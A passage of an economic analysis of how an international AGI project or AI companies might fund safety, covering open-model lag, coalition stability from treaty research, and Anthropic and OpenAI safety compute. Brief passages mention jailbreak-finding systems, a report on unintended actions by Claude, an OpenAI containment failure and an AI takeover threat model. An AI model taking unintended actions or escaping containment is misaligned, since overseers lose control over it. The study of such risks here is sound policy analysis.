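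In this example, the ten members would agree to a charge for safety if they had no alternative supplier. If they voted on a single rule for everyone, each would pay 0.15 more per unit of capability and gain safety worth 0.5, because the other nine would be paying too. With an alternative supplier, each state could vote for the same rule and then do better by leaving.

### How far behind are open models?

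The best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, are by definition at the frontier. The top row of the table therefore describes a state that can buy access to them and trusts a company, perhaps a foreign one, to keep serving it. A state without that trust could use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These are usually somewhat behind the frontier, but nobody can withdraw them once the state has downloaded a copy.

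Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch AI's general capability index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

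The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with publicly accessible data, but eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible explanation is that some developers tune their models to the public tests. If so, the longer lag is a better guide for a government that wants a model for its own unusual problems.

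An open model that is only a few months behind can also be much worse than the best closed model on the day a state has to choose. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

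Open models are nevertheless substitutes for closed ones in much commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

The value of a lead probably varies even more than its length. A few months could matter a lot to a government defending its networks against a rival with better models, but very little to one modernising its tax office. An AGI project might therefore be able to charge defence ministries much more for safety than it could charge tax offices. Its safety budget would then depend on the uses most likely to endanger outsiders.

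A project could also shorten its own lead. The more widely it served its models, the more easily outside developers could train on their outputs.

### Why competing sellers don't solve the problem

A state that cares about safety could look for a company that includes it in its product. Besley and Ghatak examine this possibility in a model of corporate social responsibility. Firms sell identical private goods, but each can promise to produce some of a public good with every sale. Only some customers care about the public good. New firms can enter freely, and any of them could serve the whole market.

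Two kinds of firm survive: those that sell the plain product at cost to customers who don't care about the public good, and those that sell a bundle to customers who do, charging just enough extra to cover the public good. This helps the customers who care without hurting anyone else. But the total public good is the same as if they had donated, because each still ignores the benefit to the others. If the value of an additional unit is inversely proportional to the total, ten such customers will fund a tenth of the efficient amount.

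A higher standard could make every caring customer better off, but competition would undermine it. Suppose every company included half a unit of safety and charged 1.15. If all ten states bought one unit each, each would pay 0.15 for safety and get a benefit of 0.5 from the safety they bought together. A new company could then offer capability alone for 1. A state that switched would save 0.15 and lose only 0.05 in safety benefits, so each state would have an incentive to switch.

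A law that requires every seller to contribute to safety can prevent this, but in the model a weak law doesn't increase total safety. If the required contribution is small, firms whose customers care about safety cut their own contributions until the total is back where it started, and the only change is that customers who don't care now pay part of the cost. A stricter law can raise safety to the efficient amount, as long as those customers still find the product worth buying at the higher price.

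Besley and Ghatak have a national government in mind, but Altemeyer-Bartscher and Rübbelke point out that no authority above states can enforce efficient provision of an international impure public good. An AGI project's members could bind themselves, but they would need another arrangement to bind outside companies and countries.

Customers also have to trust the seller, because a firm that promises a public good can pocket the money instead. Besley and Ghatak work out the profit margin at which the firm would rather keep its reputation than cheat once. If the firm values next year's profits at 90 percent of this year's, customers must pay about 22 percent more than the public good costs when they catch half of all cheating, and 111 percent more when they catch only a tenth. At that price, customers who care about the public good buy less of it.

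This could be a serious problem for AI safety, since a buyer can test a model's performance much more easily than it can check the seller's efforts to prevent a rare catastrophe. The threat of losing future business may also do little to deter cheating if the first clear sign of it is the catastrophe itself. An AGI project might do better because its members could put their own inspectors inside it. Besley and Ghatak note that firms may also invite outside groups to inspect them, although firms have less reason to do so when competition leaves them no profit to protect.

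They think the case for bundling is strongest when one organisation can produce both goods more cheaply together. Reducing child labour would be expensive for a charity, for example, but a shoe manufacturer can do it relatively simply by changing how it makes shoes. Similarly, a developer may be able to make its models safer during training at much lower cost than an outside institute could afterwards. In the ten-state example, the bundle would pay for itself if half a unit of safety cost less than 0.05. AI companies do fund some safety work today, though their motives go beyond those in this model.

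### Cutting the national safety institute

Suppose a government already funds 8 units of safety work at its own institute. It then joins the project, and its membership pays for another 5. If the government sees the two kinds of work as interchangeable and still thinks 8 units is enough, it will cut the institute's work to 3 units, leaving the total at 8.

If its membership paid for 12 units instead, the government would close the institute and the project would raise the total by 4 units to 12. Members could therefore offset a small safety programme entirely by cutting national spending, but a large one would add to the total once they had nothing left to cut.

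Countries outside the project could also cut their own safety research and rely on the project's. Requiring members to have national safety budgets would not prevent this, and members could weaken the requirement by relabelling other spending as safety.

Complete replacement seems unlikely in practice. National institutes also produce private benefits, such as advice to ministers and tests of models in the local language, which a joint project might not provide. Governments also change budgets slowly, and NATO allies offset only a small part of each other's military spending. It is less clear that the same would hold for a new safety institute, which lacks the payroll and political support of an army.

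The type of safety work a member government cuts may matter more than the amount. An institute that tests the project's models independently can catch mistakes that the project's own staff miss. If a government closed such an institute and spent the same amount on safety research inside the project, total safety spending would stay the same, but the world might be less safe.

### A bundle that should have made no difference

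In Kotchen's model, people ignore any bundle that is worse value than its parts. In *Green goods* (2008), Munro and Valente tested this in a laboratory with 66 students at Royal Holloway.

Each student divided ten tokens between themselves and a hardship fund for fellow students. A token was worth £0.50 if the student kept it and £1 if the fund received it. In another round, students could divide the tokens as before or choose a package that paid them £4.25 and the fund £0.50. The package was worse for both, since keeping nine tokens and giving one would have paid the student £4.50 and the fund £1. Students made several such decisions, knowing that one decision would be randomly selected for payment.

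| Options | Average donation when a token gives the fund £1 | Average donation when a token gives the fund £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | £2.42 | £5.30 |
| Tokens or a wasteful package that favours the student | £1.67 | £2.77 |

In the £1 version, 28 students gave less when the package was available and 14 gave more. Only nine chose the package, but average donations also fell among the students who didn't choose it, from £2.29 to £1.85. In the £2 version, where the package paid the student £4.50 and the fund £1, 15 students chose it.

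The researchers also tried a package that wasted nothing. It paid £4 to the student and £2 to the fund, which students could also do exactly with tokens. The average donation was £1.89, below the original £2.42, but the statistical evidence for this drop was weaker.

Munro and Valente suggest that some people give reluctantly and that the package gave them an excuse to give less. Another possibility is anchoring, in which people's choices move towards a number they have just seen. To check this, they offered 33 other students a package that paid the student only £2 and the fund £11. Average donations rose from £4.90 to £5.54, which could be due to chance. They take this as evidence against anchoring. However, the second experiment had half as many students, and donations moved in the direction expected from anchoring, so it doesn't rule anchoring out.

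Busko and McMahon (2017), in *Green Markets*, also found that bundles that should have made no difference reduced the total public good. But the total rose when they subsidised a bundle or made it better at producing its outputs, so bundling itself is not the problem in these experiments.

Students giving away a few pounds are a poor model of finance ministries, which have staff to compare the options and must defend their choices. But a government reluctant to fund safety could use its membership of an AGI project as an excuse to cut its own safety institute, even if only a small part of the membership fee went to safety.

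## Do private benefits keep more states in the project?

A safety fund can only collect from states that stay in the project, and a state that leaves is still protected by the others' safety work. Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, because a country that doesn't sign still gets the cooler climate that the members pay for.

### Barrett's paradox

Because no authority above states can enforce a treaty, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members must prefer staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two models that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

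Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation. Few countries join when they could gain a lot by cooperating, and nearly all join only when there is little to gain. Later papers reached the same conclusion, but mainly through simulations. *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) gave a full analytical proof thirty years after the original paper.

These papers call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Both conditions assume that when one state leaves, the others stay together and adjust their plans to the smaller group.

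*Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy* (Finus and Rübbelke, 2008) contains a simple model that shows how the paradox arises. Suppose each of ten states can fund one safety programme or none. A programme costs 1 and is worth 0.4 to every state, so no state would fund one alone. Three states acting together would each fund one, because each programme is worth 1.2 to the three of them combined. If one state then left, the other two would stop, since a programme is worth only 0.8 to them combined. The state that left would be worse off, so a coalition of three is stable. A coalition of four is unstable because one member could leave and the other three would still fund their programmes.

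Now suppose a programme is worth only 0.11 to each state. It is then worth funding only if all ten states take part, and all ten stay because any departure would end the agreement.

| Value of a programme to each state | Stable coalition | Total gain if all ten cooperated | Total gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 states | 30 | 9 |
| 0.11 | 10 states | 1 | 1 |

All the states join only when cooperation is worth almost nothing. But the coalition of three gains more in total than the coalition of ten, so a small coalition can be worth having.

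### A treaty among ten states

In the earlier ten-state example, a unit of the joint activity gives its maker capability worth b and gives every state safety worth v. Suppose m of these states sign a treaty to choose the level of activity that is best for the signatories as a group. The safety from each unit is worth mv to the group, so each member chooses a level of b + mv. Each outsider still chooses b + v.

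If a member leaves, two things change:

- Each of the m − 1 remaining members cuts its level by v, because it no longer counts the benefit to the leaver. This costs the leaver v²(m − 1) in lost safety.
- The leaver cuts its own level by v(m − 1). After subtracting the capability and safety it gives up, this saves it v²(m − 1)²/2.

The gain from staying is the first amount minus the second:

v²(m − 1)(3 − m)/2

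A member's net gain from staying is positive in a coalition of two, zero in a coalition of three and negative in any larger one. This is because the cost of leaving grows in proportion to the number of other members, but the saving grows with the square of that number. In a coalition of three, members are indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that they stay. No larger coalition is stable. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, derives the same limit for a climate treaty.

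The value of capability, b, does not appear in the formula because the capability a leaver gives up is offset by an equal extra saving in costs. Suppose that b = 9, v = 1 and all ten states have signed. Each makes 19 units, and a state that leaves makes 10. The leaver loses capability worth 81 and safety worth 18 but saves 130.5 in costs, so it gains 31.5. If capability were worth nothing, a leaver would cut its level from 10 to 1. It would lose nothing in capability and the same 18 in safety, but it would save only 49.5 in costs, which is 81 less, so it would again gain 31.5.

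A state that values capability highly has as much reason to leave as one that doesn't value it at all, because it can keep building capability outside the treaty at the level that suits it best.

A treaty with three members produces 106 units of total safety, compared with 100 without a treaty and 190 if all ten states cooperated. It achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain in net benefits. Each member gets a net benefit of 142, while each outsider gets 146 without doing the extra work.

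The limit of three members for a stable coalition also applies to a treaty that restrains dangerous capability, as long as members still build something. If each unit does more harm than good to other states, v becomes negative, but the formula uses only its square.

### Capability that only members can get

Suppose membership itself brings a benefit, e, which a state loses when it leaves. A coalition of m is then internally stable if

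e ≥ v²(m − 1)(m − 3)/2

The benefit could be a lump sum, such as a share of the project's revenue, or it could come from better capability. A state outside the project might get less than 9 from each unit of its own work because it lacks the project's chips, data and staff. The last column of the table shows how far below 9 that return would have to be for a coalition of each size to hold together without a lump sum.

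| Members | Lump-sum benefit needed (v = 1) | Total safety from all ten states with the lump sum | Loss in the value of capability outside that would also be enough (b = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 106 | None |
| 4 | 1.5 | 112 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 120 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 130 | 8.7% |
| 7 | 12 | 142 | 14.2% |
| 8 | 17.5 | 156 | 21.5% |
| 9 | 24 | 172 | 31.0% |
| 10 | 31.5 | 190 | 43.5% |

For example, if outside models were four months behind and a model stayed useful for 24 months, as in the earlier price example, capability would be worth a sixth less outside the project. That difference would keep seven members in.

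The value of capability matters again. If b were 90, a loss of only 0.4 percent would keep all ten states in the project. But if capability were exactly as good outside the project, the limit would still be three states, however valuable capability was. States stay in the project because of the difference between what they get as members and what they could get alone.

An AGI project could therefore produce a lot of private capability and still fail to keep its members. Suppose each member ran its own national AI programme and promised to follow shared safety rules. A state that left would keep its programme and drop the rules. If the members instead depended on a joint model better than anything available elsewhere, a state that left would lose access to it.

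The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, provides a benefit of this kind by restricting trade between members and non-members. Nearly every country has joined. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no such penalty for staying out. Barrett doesn't think adding the same penalty to another treaty would be enough to make it succeed, because the costs and benefits of the problem must also make the threat believable.

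### Why two papers on climate co-benefits disagree

A country that burns less coal slows climate change for everyone and cleans its own air. Economists call the local gain a co-benefit or ancillary benefit. Co-benefits are probably the closest parallel to private capability in the research on treaties. Finus and Rübbelke cite an overview of American and European studies in which co-benefits range from 0.07 to nearly 7 times the climate benefit.

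Pittel and Rübbelke (2007), in *Climate Policy and Ancillary Benefits*, conclude that co-benefits make countries more likely to join a climate treaty. They model two countries that fear a climate catastrophe. Each would act alone if the other did nothing, but would rather the other acted instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two countries gets 0 if neither participates, 2 if it participates alone, 4 if both do and 5 if only the other does. A country should then participate if it thinks the other's chance of participating is below two-thirds. A co-benefit of 0.5 from participating raises that threshold to five-sixths. Pittel and Rübbelke expect co-benefits to encourage participation most in developing countries, whose governments often worry more about local air pollution than about the climate.

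Finus and Rübbelke test the idea in three models with many countries and reach mostly negative conclusions. In one model, which has the same structure as the ten-state example, the stable coalition has three members with or without co-benefits.

In the model where each state funds one programme or none, co-benefits can reduce membership. Suppose again that a programme is worth 0.11 to every state, but now also brings its funder a private benefit of 0.5. Five states are then enough to make a programme worth funding. The stable coalition falls from ten to five, because a sixth member could leave without stopping the others from funding their programmes. The total gain rises from 1 to 3, but its share of the possible gain falls from 100 percent to 50 percent.

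In the third model, each extra cut in emissions is worth less than the one before. With three or more countries, no coalition of more than two is stable. Co-benefits make a coalition of two stable in a few more cases, but this effect almost disappears with ten countries.

The papers differ in what they assume a country does if it stays out. In Pittel and Rübbelke's model it does nothing about emissions, so only members get the co-benefit. In Finus and Rübbelke's it can still close coal plants to clean its own air, and it gets the co-benefit from doing so without having signed.

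For clean air, the second assumption seems more realistic, since no government needs a treaty to close a coal plant. For AI, which assumption is more realistic depends on the state. A country with its own leading AI companies is in the position Finus and Rübbelke describe, while a country with no chips and no company willing to serve it is closer to the one in Pittel and Rübbelke's model.

### Linking a research club to a treaty

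If a treaty doesn't offer a membership benefit, negotiators can attach one, which is called issue linkage. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, model an environmental treaty that would benefit its members but collapse because of free riding. In their model, linking the treaty to a joint research agreement that is stable by itself stabilises the treaty, because a country that leaves it also loses the research.

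Their later review, *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997), describes the general method as linking a public good to a club good. The link can offset free riding if little of the research leaks to countries that haven't signed. An AGI project that shared capability research among its members and required safety work in return would use the same method. It would also need to prevent leaks, and the short lag of open models behind closed ones suggests that this would be hard.

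The review adds that members may not want everyone to join. Joint research gives them an advantage over competitors, and the advantage shrinks as more countries share it. Some countries would then choose to stay out, while others would want to join but be refused.

In the ten-state example, suppose m members split an advantage worth 100 equally, so each gets 100/m. Up to seven states would be willing to stay. But two founding members would each have a net benefit of 190.5, and admitting a third would reduce it to 175.3. They would probably keep the third state out, although admitting it would produce more safety. This could easily happen in an AGI project if the private output were a military or commercial lead.

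### Would members carry out an exclusion?

A membership benefit deters a state from leaving only if the other members would actually withdraw it. Barrett argues that the countries responsible for a punishment must not be able to gain, separately or together, by skipping it. Carraro and Siniscalco make a similar point about trade sanctions, which may hurt some of the countries that impose them.

An AGI project would face this temptation when a former member offered to buy access. Suppose all ten states belong and the membership benefit is 32, just above the 31.5 needed. One state leaves and offers 20 for the access it has lost. If serving it costs 5, the remaining members gain 15 by accepting. But the state that left has paid only 20 to keep its membership benefit while escaping the treaty's obligations, which is worth 31.5 to it. Every other member could do the same. To prevent this, the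 project would have to refuse any offer below 31.5, even when the remaining members would gain by accepting it.

Exclusion might also push a state to build its own frontier models with less care, or to buy from a rival project. The members would then face some of the danger they had caused, so they might let the state back in on easy terms.

Still, suspending a member would probably harm an AGI project less than abandoning an ally harms a defence alliance, especially while chips are scarce and the other members could use the freed computing power. A project could also write the exclusion into its founding rules, so that members didn't have to vote for it each time. Once a state had its own copy of the weights, the project could only threaten to withhold the next model, and that threat would weaken if progress slowed.

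### Can a breakthrough replace the treaty?

Some climate experts have suggested that treaties should pay for new technology instead of requiring emissions cuts. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) reports that a 2006 paper by Barrett found this generally wouldn't help. The exception was technology with increasing returns to scale, where adoption becomes more worthwhile as more countries adopt.

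Barrett treats the cost of adopting the technology as fixed. Hoel and de Zeeuw let research reduce it and have countries decide before the research is done whether to join. With these changes, a large coalition is stable in some cases.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each of ten countries that adopts a clean technology gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Adoption costs 2.8 now, but research costing 40 would reduce that to 1, and each country would then be willing to adopt on its own. Without a treaty, the ten countries could each pay 4 for the research and then adopt, for a net benefit of 5 each.

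A coalition could skip the research and adopt the technology at its current cost. With eight members, each would get 8 − 2.8 = 5.2, slightly more than the 5 it would get if every country funded the research. With seven members, each would get only 4.2, so they would dissolve the coalition and fund the research with everyone else. A country that left the coalition of eight would therefore get 5 instead of 5.2, so a coalition of eight is stable. If the countries could not fund the research without a treaty, the stable coalition would have only three members.

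The large coalition forms because countries have a good alternative to it. In that alternative, each country pays its 4 only because it expects the others to pay, and the research fails if one doesn't. There is another equilibrium in which nobody pays. Hoel and de Zeeuw also find that when the research is too expensive to fund this way, the stable coalition achieves very little, as in Barrett's paper.

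An AGI project might similarly look for safety methods so cheap that every developer would use them out of self-interest. The project would then not need a treaty to get outsiders to use them, although someone would still have to pay for the research. It is unknown whether such cheap methods exist for the most dangerous systems. A shared testing standard might have increasing returns, since a certificate is more useful when more countries recognise it.

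### How firm is the limit of three?

The result of three depends on particular assumptions about costs and benefits. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) proves that it holds whenever benefits are linear and marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate, as in the ten-state example. With other cost curves, stable coalitions can be any size.

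Suppose each of the ten states could also fund a block of 40 units of safety-only work at 7.5 per unit. A coalition of eight would fund these blocks, because each unit is worth 8 to its members together, but a coalition of seven would not. A state that left a coalition of eight would save the 300 it spends on its own block but lose 320 in safety, because all eight blocks would stop. This net loss of 20 is more than the 17.5 the state would otherwise gain by leaving, so a coalition of eight is stable. But a coalition of three is also stable, and the states could get stuck there.

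The limit also assumes that a state expects the others to stay when it leaves. Harstad describes models with "farsighted" countries, which consider who else would leave after them. A coalition of four is unstable, so a state that leaves a coalition of five expects another to follow, leaving three. It therefore prefers to stay, which makes five stable. The next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. In the ten-state example, eight farsighted states could stay in the project without any membership benefit. This works only if states can't rejoin later, and capability still doesn't affect whether they stay if it is equally good outside the project.

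A less demanding treaty can also attract more members. The treaty in the ten-state example requires members to count each other's safety benefits in full. If it required them to count only two-ninths of those benefits, each of ten members would choose 12 units instead of 19, and none would gain by leaving. Total safety would be 120, compared with 106 when only three members cooperate fully, and every state would be better off. With an added membership benefit of 7.5, all ten members could provide 15 units each, for a total of 150. Under the strict treaty, the same benefit would keep only six members, and total safety would be 130.

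Some experimental evidence supports the pessimistic result. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition whose rules made members take full account of each other's benefits. Real treaties often have many more members. Harstad notes that 37 countries accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol and that nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, whose members set their own targets. Paris fits the idea that modest treaties attract more members, but Kyoto's 37 is far above the model's figure of three. The model is therefore more useful for showing which benefits give states a reason to stay than for predicting how many will stay.

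### One large state can matter more than the count

So far, every state has been the same size. Suppose instead that one state is five times as large as each of the other five. The large state counts the safety benefit to all five of its parts, each the size of a small state, so each part makes 14 units. Without any treaty, total safety is 120, more than a stable coalition of three equal states achieves.

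The large state also has a reason to pay others to join. If one small state joined, it would need a membership benefit of 7.5 to stay, while the large state would gain 22.5. To keep all five small states, the large state would have to give each of them 31.5, or 157.5 in total, and it would gain 162.5. The margin is only 5, and a slightly smaller state would not find it worthwhile to bring in all five. The large state could offer cheap access to its models instead of money.

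Harstad's review of the research is less encouraging about differences between countries in general, because they often make the stable coalition smaller. Payments can help, and may be necessary when countries are very unequal.

Losing the large state would reduce total safety much more than losing a small one. With all six states cooperating, total safety would be 190. It would fall to 172 if a small state left, and to 140 if the large state left, even if the five small states stayed together.

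The Kyoto Protocol lost its largest member in this way when the United States withdrew in 2001. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) compare simulations of the effect on the treaty in *Back to Kyoto?*. In their own earlier study, the treaty would have cut industrialised countries' 2010 emissions by 13.1 percent with the United States taking part, but only by 6.6 percent after the withdrawal, compared with having no treaty. In another study, the cut shrinks from 5.8 to 0.5 percent. Russia also gained bargaining power, because the treaty could hardly come into force without it.

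Buchner and colleagues then tested whether issue linkage could bring the United States back. In their simulation, countries that cooperated on the climate would also share research and new technology, and a country that didn't would lose both. The results did not support linkage as a way to get the United States to ratify the treaty.

An AGI project could have the same difficulty with the country that hosts the leading AI companies. That country could get most of the capability without joining, so its membership benefit would be small and the threat of exclusion would be weak. In the example, the large state stays because it values safety in proportion to its size. A real large state might not value safety that much, and a project of nine smaller states could then be stable while most frontier AI development happened outside it.

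## Do AI companies already pay for safety out of capability?

Several companies that build frontier AI also do safety research. They sell the capability and publish at least some of the safety work, so they are the closest existing example of what an AGI project would attempt.

### The companies' argument

Claude's constitution, the 2026 document in which Anthropic describes how its models should think and behave, argues that commercial success helps safety by letting the company do research on frontier models and giving it more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already argued that the organisation needed to be at the cutting edge of capability, because advocating for safety would not be enough on its own.

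The claim about research describes the budget channel. The claim about influence has no counterpart in the ten-state example, where one state's safety work protects the others but doesn't change how they build AI. If rivals copied a company's safety practices, the company could improve safety much more than its safety budget alone would.

Anthropic has written part of this aim into its legal form. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't set a safety budget, so the board could satisfy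 it with a large one or a small one.

### How much compute goes to safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only one week and, Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. It also leaves out salaries, and that omission could matter a lot if safety researchers use fewer chips than the people who train models.

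According to Gan's account of the October filing, serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Research, model development, internal use and free users took the rest. The filing doesn't break down that remainder, because Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

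Anthropic may have spent roughly $240 million on safety compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 4 percent of its $5.56 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. This assumes that research took the whole 73 percent that didn't serve paying customers, and that 6 percent of that was for safety. For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

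The 4 and 6 percent figures are both imprecise measures of public safety. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the page describing its alignment team, says the team trains Claude to be helpful as well as honest and harmless, and works on the assistant's persona. Customers would pay for much of that work, so counting all of it overstates public safety. But the figures also omit sales that Anthropic gave up for safety. Gan reports that the company has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace.

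A company under pressure to raise its safety share could also relabel capability work as safety work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that companies would find hard to game. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They suggest that if this definition still proved too hard to apply, narrow safety work could lose its exemption and count as capability research too. That would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would also remove a reason to do safety research.

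### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI made a much larger promise. Over the next four years, it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would do the work.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share of compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

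Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its compute reserved for safety would have shrunk as it bought more, because the promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending did in the year to mid-2026, a fifth of today's compute will be 5 percent of the total in a year and just over 1 percent in two years. The share would shrink in the same way for an AGI project whose founding treaty reserved a fixed amount of compute for safety.

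### Customers or investors?

The budget channel requires a surplus, and OpenAI doesn't have one. It had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers therefore covered less than half of its costs. Investors are paying for the rest, including some of the safety work, because they expect future profits from capability.

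Anthropic was in a similar position until recently. It lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow at plus $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That margin is worth about $1.8 billion, more than seven times the rough estimate for one quarter's safety compute.

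So Anthropic could probably afford several times as much safety research with what it earns from customers. It could also spend its savings. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, about $10 billion less than the total it had ever raised.

The surplus may not last. Fried puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion and notes that they include minimum payments for years ahead, whereas many customers pay by usage and can leave. If sales fell, managers would have to cut spending outside those contracts, and customers would hardly notice a cut to research on preventing a rare catastrophe.

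Anthropic says that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. According to Fried, some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from other developers distilling its models. If they are right, Anthropic is funding safety partly by selling competitors the means to catch up.

### Chips are scarcer than money

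Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep scarce compute for research. This suggests that Anthropic values an extra hour of research compute more than the revenue that hour would earn from customers. Its decision about safety is then mostly about how to divide the research compute.

Gan concludes that, at least on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research and not from customers' share. In the model, this holds whenever capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute. In those accounts, at least 73 percent of compute goes to something other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

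In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) use an example company to illustrate a similar proposal. The safeguard classifiers in the table are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The published figures don't add up to exactly 100 percent.

| Use of compute | Example company | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
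| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety and other non-capability research nearly triples, but most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. If they would pay for it, the company's revenue would rise in the short run, but its AI development would slow. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable.

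A company that made this change alone would probably fall behind and could lose customers to rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. If that is right, competition limits the share Anthropic devotes to safety more than a shortage of money does.

### What outsiders receive

Companies publish a good deal of safety work that others, including rivals, can use without paying. For example, Anthropic's alignment team has released a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, and an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents.

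Other safety work is more closely tied to a company's own product. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company finished in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The system was meant to match all the outsiders who had earned rewards for finding ways past Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system protects everyone from people who might misuse Claude, but it makes another company's model safer only if Anthropic shares the method.

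Capability can also serve the public directly. Anthropic's benefit report says that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The full benefit depends on the software's maintainers, whom Anthropic's customers don't pay, fixing those flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

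AI companies have mostly kept data about their own progress private, but that began to change in late 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to write code or act as an assistant. Anthropic published its own loss curve a month later, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explicitly presents it as a response to OpenAI's.

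Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to cross shared limits, based on loss and other measures, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Neither company gave up any compute by publishing a curve, so their disclosures are weak evidence that a company can influence its rivals. They do show one company disclosing more because another did.

### Inspectors inside the companies

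Outsiders need to know what a company does as well as what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's plan, announced in September, may have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI also had a serious containment failure that month, which explains its decision at least as well.

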